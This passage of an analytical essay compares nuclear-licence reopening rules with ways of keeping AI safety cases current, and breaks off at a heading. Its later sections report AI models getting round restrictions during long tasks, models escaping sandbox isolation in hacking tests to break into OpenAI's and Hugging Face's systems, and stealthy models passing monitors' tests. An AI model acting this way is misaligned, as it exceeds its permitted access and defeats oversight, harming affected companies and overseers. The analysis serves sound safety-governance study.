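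The staff's warning gave reason to doubt Exelon's figure but did not show that it was wrong. During the hearing, Exelon had to show that its monitoring would keep the plant safe, so an unanswered doubt about its methods could have been enough to defeat it. Closing the record shifted the burden of proof to the groups, who then had to show that the outcome would probably have been different. The NRC wanted them to provide something close to a rebutting defeater, meaning evidence that a claim is false. The groups received the analysis they had asked for but had no chance to question it.

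A later motion was stronger. Before the NRC's final decision, Exelon found a rust stain and a small blister in the protective coating of the drywell shell, which had been the subject of the hearing. NRC staff inspected the plant and concluded that the corrosion was very slow and of very low safety significance. The groups asked the NRC to reopen the record and admit the inspection report. The NRC refused, although one commissioner, Gregory Jaczko, would have admitted the report. The evidence was physical, concerned the right plant and was certainly new, so the motion depended on whether it would have changed the result. A small blister may well not have changed it. But the NRC was relying on its own staff's assessment of the damage, and outsiders could not cross-examine the staff about it.

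The court denied the groups' petition in May 2011, after asking the parties whether the Fukushima accident two months earlier affected the case and deciding that it did not. Oyster Creek closed in 2018 without ever having the pipe break the shell was meant to contain, so its later history does not show whether the NRC was right.

### Operating while a motion is pending

Filing a motion to reopen does not by itself stop a plant from running. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Oystershell Alliance v. NRC* (1986), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the NRC acted lawfully when it authorised full-power operation of the Waterford 3 plant in Louisiana while two motions to reopen were pending.

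Under the decision, the licence stays in force while a motion to reopen is considered. If a motion suspended the licence automatically, opponents could get a suspension without proving their case, and they could file another motion when the first failed. But if a motion turns out to be justified, people living near the plant have borne the risk in the meantime. For an AI model, the same rule is easier to accept when the feared harm would build up slowly and the developer could reverse it than when a single misuse could kill many people.

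### What the reform of 2025 and 2026 changed

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep existing ones running within a year. He also told it to streamline its hearings. The NRC wrote on its web page about the resulting proposal that one aim was to keep later challenges from delaying licences unnecessarily.

The NRC's proposed rule of March 2026 would keep the tests of timeliness, significance and a different result, but change when they begin to apply. Under existing precedent, a record closes when the hearing ends, or earlier if the board has disposed of every contention. Under the proposal, it would close automatically on a date announced at the outset, around when the board should have decided the first round of contentions. New objections after that date would have to meet the reopening tests, even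 if NRC staff were still reviewing the application. Contentions already pending would keep the record open, but only for the issues they raised. The agency reasoned that its timetable left room for two full consecutive hearings, and that only critical issues should delay a licence beyond that.

The proposal would also narrow the significance test. An opponent could not raise an environmental issue if the agency had relied on a categorical exclusion, which exempts an action from detailed environmental study because the agency considers that type of action to have no significant effects.

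The NRC announced the final rule on 30 October 2026, and it applies to hearing opportunities that open on or after 3 December. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) and Gayed both describe faster hearings on three tracks, with a target completion date in each hearing notice. Gayed adds that the NRC dropped some proposals, including a requirement that opponents present more of their case at the start. Neither mentions a change to the reopening tests or what happened to the automatic closing date. That date matters as much as the wording of the tests because an earlier closing date would subject more objections to the higher standard.

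### New evidence and old mistakes

A party may have no new evidence but still think the agency got it wrong. The Supreme Court dealt with this in *ICC v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers* (1987). Railway unions had asked the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railways, to reconsider a ruling about whose crews could run trains over another company's tracks. The Commission refused, and the unions challenged the refusal in court.

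The Supreme Court held that a court can review an agency's refusal to reopen a decision when the request is based on new evidence or changed circumstances, though only for abuse of discretion. A court cannot review the refusal if the party alleges only a material error on the original record. The party could have challenged the original decision before the deadline for going to court, and that deadline would mean nothing if the party could ask the agency to reconsider and then challenge its refusal. The agency can still correct its own mistakes. If it reopens the matter and issues a new order, the parties can challenge that order even if it only repeats the old one.

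Much criticism of AI safety claims would fail this test. The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case objected to an unsupported premise and cited an incident older than the case itself, so they were mainly alleging material error. If DeepMind had been a federal agency and the time for appeal had passed, no court could have made it reconsider. The Supreme Court's rule is fair to a party that could read the agency's reasons and appeal in time, but the DeepMind reviewers had no way to appeal.

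European Union law gives more scope for correcting one kind of old mistake. In *Kühne & Heitz* (case C-453/00), the Dutch authorities demanded money back from a Dutch poultry exporter that had received export refunds on chicken legs, after deciding that the legs belonged in a different customs category. The company lost its final appeal in 1991, and the Dutch court that heard it did not ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret the category. In 1994, in another company's case, the European court interpreted the category in a way that supported the exporter.

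The European court ruled in 2004 that EU law does not in general require authorities to reopen final decisions, because people need legal certainty. But the Dutch authority had to re-examine this one because four conditions held together:

1. National law gave it the power to reopen the decision.
2. The decision had become final through a judgment of a court of last instance.
3. A later ruling of the European court showed that this judgment rested on a misinterpretation of EU law, and the national court had not referred the question.
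4. The company complained as soon as it learned of the later ruling.

The authority also had to avoid harming the interests of third parties. No new facts had emerged about the chicken legs, only an authoritative reading of the law. Similarly, an AI regulator might accept a model based on its own reading of a legal risk threshold, and a higher court might later reject that reading in a case about another model. Under the American distinction, the first model's critics might struggle to show more than an old error. Under *Kühne & Heitz*, they would have a claim to a second look, but only if they had taken the original dispute to the highest court.

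### Limits on the regulator

Finality would do little for a licence holder if outsiders had to meet a high standard but the regulator could change its mind at will. The NRC's backfit rule (10 CFR 50.109) restrains the agency itself. A backfit is a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that the NRC requires because it has adopted a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. Under the 1988 version of the rule, the NRC has to show that the change would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that the increase justifies the cost.

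The NRC does not have to make this showing if the change is needed for adequate protection or to bring the plant into line with existing requirements. The D.C. Circuit struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it might have let the agency consider cost when deciding how much protection was adequate. Finality therefore protects a plant owner only from demands for safety beyond the legal minimum.

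Suppose someone develops a cheap filter that slightly reduces the misuse of an AI model already in service. The British standard of "as low as reasonably practicable" would normally require the developer to install it. Under a backfit rule, the regulator would first have to show a substantial gain in safety, so it could not require this filter, however cheap. The rule stops regulators from overloading a company with minor demands, but it also means that some worthwhile improvements never happen.

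### Evidence that only reopening would produce

No AI law appears to apply the NRC's reopening test, or a similar one, to frontier models. The European Union's AI Act and California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, impose duties on developers but do not require them to win a licence at a hearing, so there is no hearing record to close. Whether the test would suit AI is therefore a hypothetical question.

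The most serious objection is that a critic may be unable to get the required evidence without the developer's help. Suppose a critic discovers a way of prompting a model that makes it much better at planning laboratory work, and wants to reopen the claim that the model gives novices no serious help with biological weapons. To show that the decision would probably have been different, the critic has to show that real novices now succeed more often. That could take another laboratory trial on the scale of Hong and colleagues', using a version of the model without its safety filters, which only the developer can supply. The critic may have good grounds for running such a trial without being able to say how it would turn out. A board that insisted on a likely different result would be asking for the trial's outcome before the trial could be run.

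Defenders can answer that the rule requires a competent expert's affidavit, not a finished study. But in the metal fatigue motion, an expert did give an opinion, and the board dismissed it as speculation because he could not point to a flaw in the calculation for that plant.

Outsiders should have the evidence before the record closes. In nuclear licensing, they have much of it. The NRC puts applications, its correspondence with applicants and its guidance in a searchable public database, and cited this as one reason it stopped requiring its staff to compile a separate file for each hearing. AI developers publish far less about their models, so it would be fair to ask a developer that wants the protection of finality to disclose more first.

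Defenders can also point out that an agency may investigate a doubt without reopening the decision. NRC staff did this when they asked plants to check the Green's function results. If Exelon's fuller analysis had put the usage factor above 1.0, the groups would have had the evidence they needed for a motion to reopen. This seems to be the best reply, because a modest doubt is enough to justify a test, and the decision is reopened only if the result is bad. But this approach works only if someone independent has the staff and legal power to order the test, and if outsiders can see the results.

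Deadlines make the problem worse when evidence arrives in pieces. Suppose a model was accepted with a safety margin of ten points, and four findings, three months apart, each remove three. Only together do they change the result. A critic who files each finding within 30 days loses every time because no single finding is material. Waiting for all four means filing the first nine months after it appeared, which is too late. A sensible board would consider the findings together, perhaps by deciding that the issue became material with the fourth, or by using the exception for exceptionally grave issues. Section 2.326 allows the board to use that exception but does not require it to.

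### Reactors change slowly

The engineers at Oyster Creek had used the same minimum thickness for the drywell shell since the early 1990s. Inspectors can measure how fast steel corrodes, and Exelon could reasonably plan to inspect the affected region every four years. Under such conditions, most of the relevant evidence is available at the first hearing, and later evidence is either unusual or something a party should have found earlier.

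Even if a released AI model doesn't change, its users may discover better prompts, developers may connect it to new tools, and people may use it in ways nobody tested. New evidence is then routine, and much of it will be material. A rule meant to make reopening an "extraordinary action" (the NRC's phrase, quoted by the Third Circuit) would either admit most of this evidence and so fail to provide finality, or exclude evidence that ought to change the decision.

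Supporters of finality reply that the principle protects only what someone actually decided. A new model needs a new decision, and so does an old model in a new use. American law recognises changed circumstances, as well as new evidence, as a ground for reopening. Reactor licences run for a fixed term, and a renewal hearing covers only the effects of ageing because the NRC's everyday oversight covers the rest. Many countries add a periodic safety review. On this view, developers should state a claim's scope narrowly and defend the claim firmly within that scope.

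This meets the objection in principle but makes finality less useful. If a developer claims only that a model is safe with the tools and prompting methods available at the time, the claim may need replacing within months, and a strong presumption in its favour is of little use to a hospital that planned to use the model for years. If the developer claims more so that customers can rely on it for longer, it asks for the same presumption in favour of predictions that its tests did not cover. Buhl and colleagues' safety margin for a year of improvement is a compromise between the two, and its value depends on how well the developer can forecast that improvement.

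Finality also presupposes a fair first hearing. In *Deukmejian v. NRC* (1984), a plant had separate proceedings for low-power and full-power operation, and the NRC had made opponents of an extended low-power licence meet the standard for reopening the full-power case. The D.C. Circuit held that this denied them a hearing they were entitled to. The NRC now reads the ruling as requiring it to give people at least one opportunity to take part before it closes a record. Outsiders usually first see the safety case for an AI model when the developer releases it, if they see it at all. A developer that then asked them for new evidence of a likely different result would be applying a reopening standard to people who had never had a hearing.

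## The case for provisional acceptance: review dates, triggers and monitored assumptions

At Oyster Creek, opponents of the licence had to show that their new evidence would probably have changed the decision. Supporters of provisional acceptance would leave the burden of proof with the developer, as it was before release. In their view, acceptance means that the developer has shown its model to be safe enough under the conditions it considered, for as long as those conditions last. The developer has to make its case again when a review date arrives, a trigger occurs, or monitoring shows that an assumption no longer holds. A critic who wants a second review needs to show only that the date has passed or the event has happened, and does not have to predict what the review will find.

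The main argument for provisional acceptance is that evidence about an AI model, such as Hong and colleagues' trial, goes out of date even if nobody challenges it. The developer also holds most of the evidence, so it can re-examine a claim more easily than an outsider can. A scheduled review takes place even if every critic has run out of time or money, whereas under a finality rule the claim would stand because nobody challenged it.

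Under strict provisional acceptance, permission to use a model lapses on a set date unless the developer has renewed its case. Under a milder version, the model stays in use during the review, and permission ends only if the model fails the review. A hospital can plan around a known expiry date more easily than around a dispute that may start at any time. Defenders of finality would object that nobody can plan around a permission that might lapse, which is a fair complaint about a lapse without warning.

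### Review dates

Nuclear regulators in many countries, though not the United States, require a periodic safety review of each reactor, usually every ten years. The operator examines subjects such as ageing equipment, accident analysis and staffing. It compares the plant with current standards and those in force when it was built, and looks for reasonably practicable improvements. No one has to file an objection to start the review. The review also considers whether a plant that meets its licence should be safer than the licence requires, a question that the American backfit rule largely keeps closed.

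American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review each pesticide registration at least every 15 years, to check that the product still meets the legal standard as the science develops. This is a mild form of provisional acceptance, because a registration does not expire when the agency is late, and the agency must follow a separate procedure to cancel it. The agency has been late, and Congress moved the first deadline for older products from October 2022 to October 2026.

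The European Union has tried something closer to the strict version. It approves a pesticide's active ingredient for a limited period, normally ten years at first, and the manufacturer must apply for renewal. But if regulators fall behind through no fault of the manufacturer, the European Commission extends the approval. It extended approval of the weedkiller glyphosate, which was due to expire in December 2022, and then renewed it for ten years in November 2023. A strict deadline tends to become a mild one when the reviewers are late, because regulators are reluctant to take a widely used product off the market over their own delay.

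Ten or fifteen years is longer than most AI models stay in use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a much shorter interval. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the catastrophic risks from its models. Each report covers all the models in public use on a chosen date, which may be up to 30 days before publication, and the riskiest of the models only its staff use. For each type of threat, Anthropic has to set out its evidence and safeguards, analyse the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It therefore has to make the case again for older models, even if nobody has questioned them, although it may assess similar models as a group.

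Anthropic must also report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards changed or fell short of what the previous report described, and explain how this affected the level of risk. It must list the safety goals it missed. If it put a high-risk model into internal use between reports, it must discuss whether that decision still seems reasonable given what it has learned since.

This last duty does not extend to public releases. Anthropic has to reassess the risk that a released model poses now, but not whether the evidence it had at the time justified the release. The present risk matters more to anyone the model might harm, but a company that doesn't revisit its original decision may repeat any mistake it made.

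Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, called for a comprehensive assessment of its models every three months. In October 2024 the company relaxed this to an assessment after six months' worth of improvements made after initial training, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that combines computing power with gains in efficiency. It said the three-month schedule had pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods. A company has an obvious interest in fewer deadlines, but the explanation is plausible, because the same people have less time for each review when they have to do more of them.

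### Triggers between reviews

Since a model can become more dangerous the week after a review, developers also need triggers. Anthropic's policy has two, which it calls off-cycle updates. The first requires Anthropic to publish an analysis of a model's risks when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second requires an analysis within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed. This internal trigger applies to the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting and the risk that it automates research and development.

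Neither trigger plainly covers a new finding about a model that Anthropic has already assessed. Suppose a month after a Risk Report, an outside researcher discovers a way to prompt a released model that makes it far more useful to someone building a biological weapon. The first trigger does not apply because Anthropic is not releasing anything. The second does not apply because it excludes weapons. Even for the risks it includes, it compares one model with all the models Anthropic has analysed, and this model is already among them. The wording does not mention new findings, although someone could argue that the model as now understood is riskier than the model as then analysed.

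Anthropic could therefore leave the finding for its next Risk Report, up to six months after the last. If the finding came just after the date a report covers, it could miss that report and wait nearly seven months for the next. The policy allows Anthropic to act or publish sooner, and it might well do so, but a critic could not cite a rule requiring it to.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a broader list. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may choose another way to comply, and that the Commission's powers to enforce the underlying duties start on 2 August 2026. Anthropic has signed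 the Code.

By the time a model goes on the market, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report. This report contains a detailed justification for judging the model's risks acceptable, and a list of the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

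1. One of the conditions that the developer listed has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, its tendencies or the resources available to it have changed materially or are about to, for example through further training, extra tools or more computation during use.
3. The ways in which people use the model, or the systems they build it into, have changed materially or are about to.
4. A serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
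5. New developments materially weaken the link between the old tests and real use, materially improve testing methods, or give some other reason to think the risk assessment materially inaccurate.

The researcher's prompting method would fall under the fifth example. The fourth is also broad, since an accident with a competitor's model can be enough.

Both the Code and the NRC's reopening rule depend on materiality, but the Code sets a lower standard. A signatory must act once it has reasonable grounds to think its justification has been undermined, so an undercutting defeater can be enough, even if the model may turn out to be safe.

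The deadline for an update depends on what triggered it. For most triggers, the developer should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" of learning about the problem. If the developer is changing the model, it must complete a full risk assessment and the update before putting the changed version on the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The developer must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, although a developer acting in good faith may delay by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report straight away.

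The developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and resources have not changed since the last one, if a more capable model will be released within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to or safer than a reference model the developer has already assessed. The first exception is a weakness, because people can learn something alarming about a model that has not changed. In that case only the fifth trigger remains, which has no fixed deadline and depends on the developer recognising that the new information is material.

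| What happens | Anthropic's policy | The European Commission's Code |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a significantly more capable model | Published risk analysis on release | Model Report by the time the model goes on the market |
| Internal use of a significantly riskier model | Published analysis within 30 days of that judgement, for two kinds of risk | No Model Report until the model goes on the market |
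| Further training or new tools for an assessed model | Next Risk Report, unless the result counts as a significantly more capable model | Update before the changed version goes on the market |
| New uses of an assessed model | Next Risk Report | Update within a reasonable time |
| Serious incident or near miss | Next Risk Report | Update within a reasonable time |
| Better test, or a flaw in an old one | Next Risk Report | Update within a reasonable time |
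| Nothing but the passage of time | Risk Report every three to six months on all public models | Update every six months for the most capable models, with three exceptions |

Anthropic's list is better for models kept inside the company, while the Code's is better for models already in use. Anthropic has signed the Code, so it has to follow both. It may have to send the AI Office an updated Model Report because of a finding that, under its own policy, would otherwise wait until the next Risk Report. But the public might not learn much from the update, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

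A trigger in the Code reopens both the conclusion and the argument for it, but the model can normally stay on the market while the developer reassesses the risks. The developer must identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are acceptable, though it need not repeat parts of the old assessment that are still sound. If it decides that the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must take whatever steps are necessary, which may mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. It must then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

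### Monitored assumptions

Someone has to notice that a trigger has occurred. In 2015 Denney, Pai and Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which engineers use operating data to keep the safety argument up to date throughout a system's life. In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier AI. Their method links the claims in a safety case to measurements, so that the developer could see which claims to revisit when a measurement changed.

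Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, complain that the early research on dynamic safety cases did not explain how to define monitors, connect an alarm to a claim, or respond to the alarm. They turn to UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, which requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes, while leading indicators count warning signs, such as a backup system switching on unexpectedly. The standard does not allow a manufacturer to rely on lagging indicators alone.

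Suppose that a hospital uses an AI model to summarise patients' records, and that the main danger is a summary that omits a severe allergy. The path from claim to alert might look like this:

1. The developer claims that the model omits a recorded severe allergy from no more than 1 in 10,000 summaries.
2. The claim depends on the assumption that the records in the developer's tests resemble the hospital's.
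3. As an indicator, the hospital counts the omissions that its pharmacists find when they check summaries against the full records.
4. The threshold is six omissions in 20,000 summaries.
5. At the sixth omission, the hospital alerts the developer, who must treat the claim as undecided.

The developer's evidence is a run of 30,000 tests without an omission. If the true rate of omission is p, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of such a run is

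(1 − p)³⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

This chance is 5% when p is almost exactly 1 in 10,000, and smaller when p is higher. Statisticians call that value of p the 95% upper bound, and it is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

If the claim is true, the hospital should expect about two omissions at most in its first 20,000 summaries. Counts of rare, independent events approximately follow the Poisson distribution, so with an average of two, the chance of six or more is

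1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7%. Either the hospital has been unlucky or the claim is false. That is enough to reopen the claim.

All six omissions were in the hospital's summaries, which make up 20,000 of the 50,000 tests and summaries combined. If omissions were equally likely in test records and hospital records, the chance of this would be 0.4⁶, or about 0.4%, so the hospital's records probably differ from the test records in some way that matters. The developer might reply that six omissions in 50,000 is a rate of only 1.2 in 10,000, and that a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce six or more 38% of the time. But that calculation assumes that the two kinds of record are alike, which is the assumption in question. The alert therefore counts against the claim and also weakens the inference from the tests.

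When a count like this one crosses its threshold, the right response is to re-examine the claim, perhaps with extra checks by the pharmacists in the meantime. Ratiu and colleagues treat a crossed threshold as proof that the claim is false. That goes too far here, because the count would cross the threshold by chance 1.7% of the time even at the highest rate the claim allows.

The hospital could lower the threshold to five omissions, but it would then get a false alarm about 5% of the time when the true rate is at the claimed limit. A threshold of six, however, is poor at detecting small changes. If the true rate were double the limit, a batch of 20,000 summaries would trigger the alert only about 21% of the time, compared with 93% at five times the limit. The right threshold also depends on how many omissions the pharmacists catch. If they catch only half, the hospital should expect to see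 one omission at the limit instead of two, and should lower the threshold to four to keep a similar rate of false alarms.

Counting failures works for an error that a hospital can expect to see a few times a year, but not for the rarest and worst harms. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that safety assurance for systems able to cause severe harm typically calls for failure rates of about that size, and that engineers know no way to establish them by testing a system only from the outside. For such harms, developers have to rely on leading indicators, such as the number of people who find a way past a filter, and on an argument about how those indicators relate to the harm.

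### A safety case meant to last four months

The DeepMind review shows that a prominent AI safety case contained few of these provisions. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not simply adopt one another's. Then they divided up the work. They built a model of the whole system that DeepMind's staff might use, traced how it could cause severe harm, and weighed the test results. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, listed the defeaters they found, and criticised each other's lists. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

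DeepMind expected its case to hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers thought this too informal because DeepMind did not connect the period to anything measurable. They recommended that a developer state and justify how long its case should remain valid, and say what would end that period sooner. Their suggested triggers included updates to the model, jumps in capability found in continuous testing, changes in where and how people use the model, and new intelligence about threats. They also wanted measurable limits on the model version, setting and capability level the case covers, and a procedure for collecting near misses and odd behaviour and adding them to the record of known hazards.

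Most of these triggers resemble the Code's. The reviewers' more original point is that a developer's own work on capabilities may make its safety claim false. This differs from Oyster Creek, where nobody was working to speed up the corrosion. DeepMind's case rests on the model's lack of stealth and of situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its own circumstances. But a model that understands its circumstances can work on its own for longer, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers want. The reviewers therefore ask such developers to explain why a claim should still hold as they improve the capabilities that would defeat it.

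They also found that DeepMind had tested only part of the system that people would use. They divide the system into eleven components, including memory, access to tools, safety monitors and human reviewers, and DeepMind's tests covered only the language model at the centre. A model that shows little awareness of its surroundings in a test may gain some from stored notes or from documents its users supply. A trigger that fires only when the developer retrains the model would miss this change.

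A review like this one is too slow for a claim that lasts only four months. If the team had started on the day DeepMind published its case, it would have finished about a month before the claim expired, but the review appeared in April 2026, eleven months after the case. The reviewers leave open whether a faster cycle is possible. Developers could speed it up by letting outsiders start before release, or by marking the changes in each new case so that reviewers could concentrate on them.

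### Renewal as ritual

An organisation that has to renew a claim twice a year may start to treat renewal as a formality. Staff may copy the last report, update the date and figures, and reach the same conclusion, without being able to imagine a result that would have changed it. During the drafting of the Code, industry critics argued that fixed six-monthly assessments had no connection to risk and would divert safety engineers into redundant paperwork. Anthropic's experience with its three-month schedule supports the point about diverted effort, but it does not show that the assessments were uninformative.

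The Code does not require a signatory to repeat an assessment that still fits the risks. Each updated Model Report must include a changelog that describes what has changed and why, which makes simple copying easier to spot. Signatories must also assess their general safety framework every year and record any failure to follow it, with the reasons.

A changelog is useful only if someone reads it. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They wrote that its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, and that nobody had the job of following new developments in AI and working out their implications for the Office. More reports could therefore leave the Office with less time to judge each one.

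*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated vehicles, describes a related problem in the car industry, the widespread habit of "wrapping up". This means putting a safety argument together at the end from whatever documents already exist. The paper cites earlier work that blames this habit for arguments biased towards the evidence at hand, and that links the bias to serious incidents in aviation and elsewhere. A renewal that starts from the previous report carries the same risk, because its writers will tend to look for evidence that fits the old argument.

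Loba and colleagues propose that engineers develop the safety argument and the vehicle together from the first design, and keep revising the argument after the vehicle is on the road. If a developer did this with an AI model, reviewers would have an up-to-date argument to check at each review date, and there would be less paperwork. The proposal is plausible but largely untried. Loba and colleagues illustrate it with a worked example of a vehicle that leaves the conditions it was designed for, but give no data on whether companies that follow the process have fewer accidents.

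A simple test of whether renewal has become a formality is to ask the developer beforehand which results would make it restrict or withdraw the model. The Code requires something close to this, a list of conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. But the developer writes the list, and a cautious legal department may prefer a short, vague one.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

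An indicator can monitor only an assumption that someone has thought to write down. The hospital in the example counts missing allergies, and that count could stay at zero even if the model began to confuse two patients with the same name. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own approach. They list the objection that no set of indicators can be sufficient for a complex system in an open world, and they point out that a claim can be false while all its indicators look normal.

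They reply with "meta-indicators", which monitor the indicators. One detects accidents that happen without earlier warning from the indicators lower down in the safety case. Another detects new alarms that arrive before engineers have finished analysing the previous ones, a sign that the organisation can no longer keep up. A third detects alarms that recur after a supposed repair. These are sensible checks, and a manufacturer with thousands of cars on the road can learn from small accidents before a large one happens. But the first works only after something has gone wrong, so it offers little protection against a failure that is catastrophic the first time it happens.

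A different reply is to make the triggers less specific. Anthropic's original policy relied on prespecified evaluations and required a sixfold safety buffer. The company dropped both in October 2024, partly because predefined tests might miss emerging risks and partly because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. It now has to argue its case from all the available evidence. The fifth example in the Code is similarly open-ended, because any reason to think the assessment is materially inaccurate counts as a trigger. Broad wording can cover failures that nobody predicted, but it also gives the developer more room to decide that nothing material has happened. A fixed threshold, such as a count of six omissions, leaves much less room for argument. A developer can reasonably use fixed thresholds for the failures it can foresee and a general duty for the rest.

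The general duty works better when more people are looking for problems. Under the Code, signatories must monitor their models after release, and the suggested methods include rewards for finding flaws, anonymous reporting channels and searches of public forums. They must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, except for models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. This would give a critic who needs an unfiltered model for a laboratory trial a way to request one, which the NRC's reopening rule does not. Signatories may not normally delay publication of the results by more than 30 business days.

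None of this helps much if a model can hide the failure. The DeepMind reviewers argue that tests for stealth are useful only for a limited time, because a model that becomes stealthy enough will pass them. From then on, the indicator gives the same reading for a harmless model and a dangerous one, and running the test more often adds nothing. Developers would need a different kind of evidence, such as from methods that examine a model's internal workings. They would also need a reason to look for it while every indicator was normal. A fixed review date provides one, as long as the review covers whether the old tests still work.

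## The case for limited release: pause, repair and restore

Review dates and triggers work best when someone already suspects what might go wrong. Supporters of limited release want to find failures nobody suspected by letting a few people use the model while the developer watches closely. When something goes wrong, the developer pauses the model, repairs it and restores it, then uses the failure as a test for later models. *Deployment corrections* (2023) explored contingency plans in case pre-release checks on frontier models fall short, and in 2026 the largest developers had to put such plans into practice.

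OpenAI argued in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that test conditions never perfectly match actual use. The mismatch matters more when a model works alone for hours or days, because it has more chances to do something unwanted, and a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. A developer that waited for a complete set of tests would never release anything, but if it released a model to everybody after incomplete tests, it would encounter the remaining failures across its whole user base.

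Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in 1 task out of 1,000, and no test has revealed it. If the developer's staff first use the model for 3,000 tasks, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

and the developer should expect about three. A public release covering three million tasks would produce about 3,000. Limited release finds the same fault at a thousandth of the cost, provided that the monitors notice the failure, the staff set tasks like the public's, and the company can live with three failures. It does little about a disaster that happens once in a million tasks, which 3,000 tasks would miss 99.7% of the time.

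A pause also reverses the rule at Waterford 3, where the plant could run at full power while motions to reopen were pending. In a pause, the developer withdraws permission first and then works out what was wrong with the safety claim. This is easy with a model that only the developer's own staff use, but much harder with one that hospitals depend on.

### OpenAI's internal pause

OpenAI's example was a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a geometry conjecture posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When staff began to use it, the model sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task, where earlier models would have given up. OpenAI's tests had not caught this, so the company paused access. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt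 it.

To check the repair, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

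The replay is evidence that the repair worked, at least in part, on the failures OpenAI knew about. But OpenAI did not publish the number of replays or the share of actions the safeguards caught, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the evidence is. If it ran 20 replays and found no serious misses, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious misses would be 14%. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model might not attempt the same action in a replay, because its behaviour varies and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the model attempted the action in only 10 of the 20 replays, the bound would rise to 26%.

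One of the missed actions had no effect only because it timed out. It might have been minor anyway, but OpenAI did not explain whether it rated actions by their actual or potential effects. Safeguards tend to do well on the failures that inspired them, and OpenAI did not report whether it had withheld any of the replayed cases from the people who built these safeguards. The weeks of use after the restoration are better evidence than the replay in that they could have revealed new failures, but weaker in that OpenAI could count only the failures that a monitor or a user noticed.

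### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published this account, its investigators linked suspicious activity on its network to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July. While being tested for hacking ability, its models had escaped the isolation meant to keep them off the internet and broken into both companies' systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced the safeguards for these tests to find out what the models could do. The monitors it used on most of its internal coding work were not running either. The incident therefore shows how little the repair to the long-running model covered, not that the repair had failed. OpenAI had improved its protection in one setting while models in another were running without it.

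Earlier in July, OpenAI had tried a shorter round of repair and restoration, and it failed. On 4 July the models' activity knocked out an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one route the models had used, and rebuilt the service, and the hacking tests resumed. By 8 July the models had found another way onto the internet, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. One team had noticed signs of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know how significant those signs were and repaired the damage without understanding its cause.

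OpenAI later found that its improved monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. This result is useful but has the same weakness as the replay, because investigators had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors' detection of this type of behaviour. The company also promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

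### Astra and the August pause

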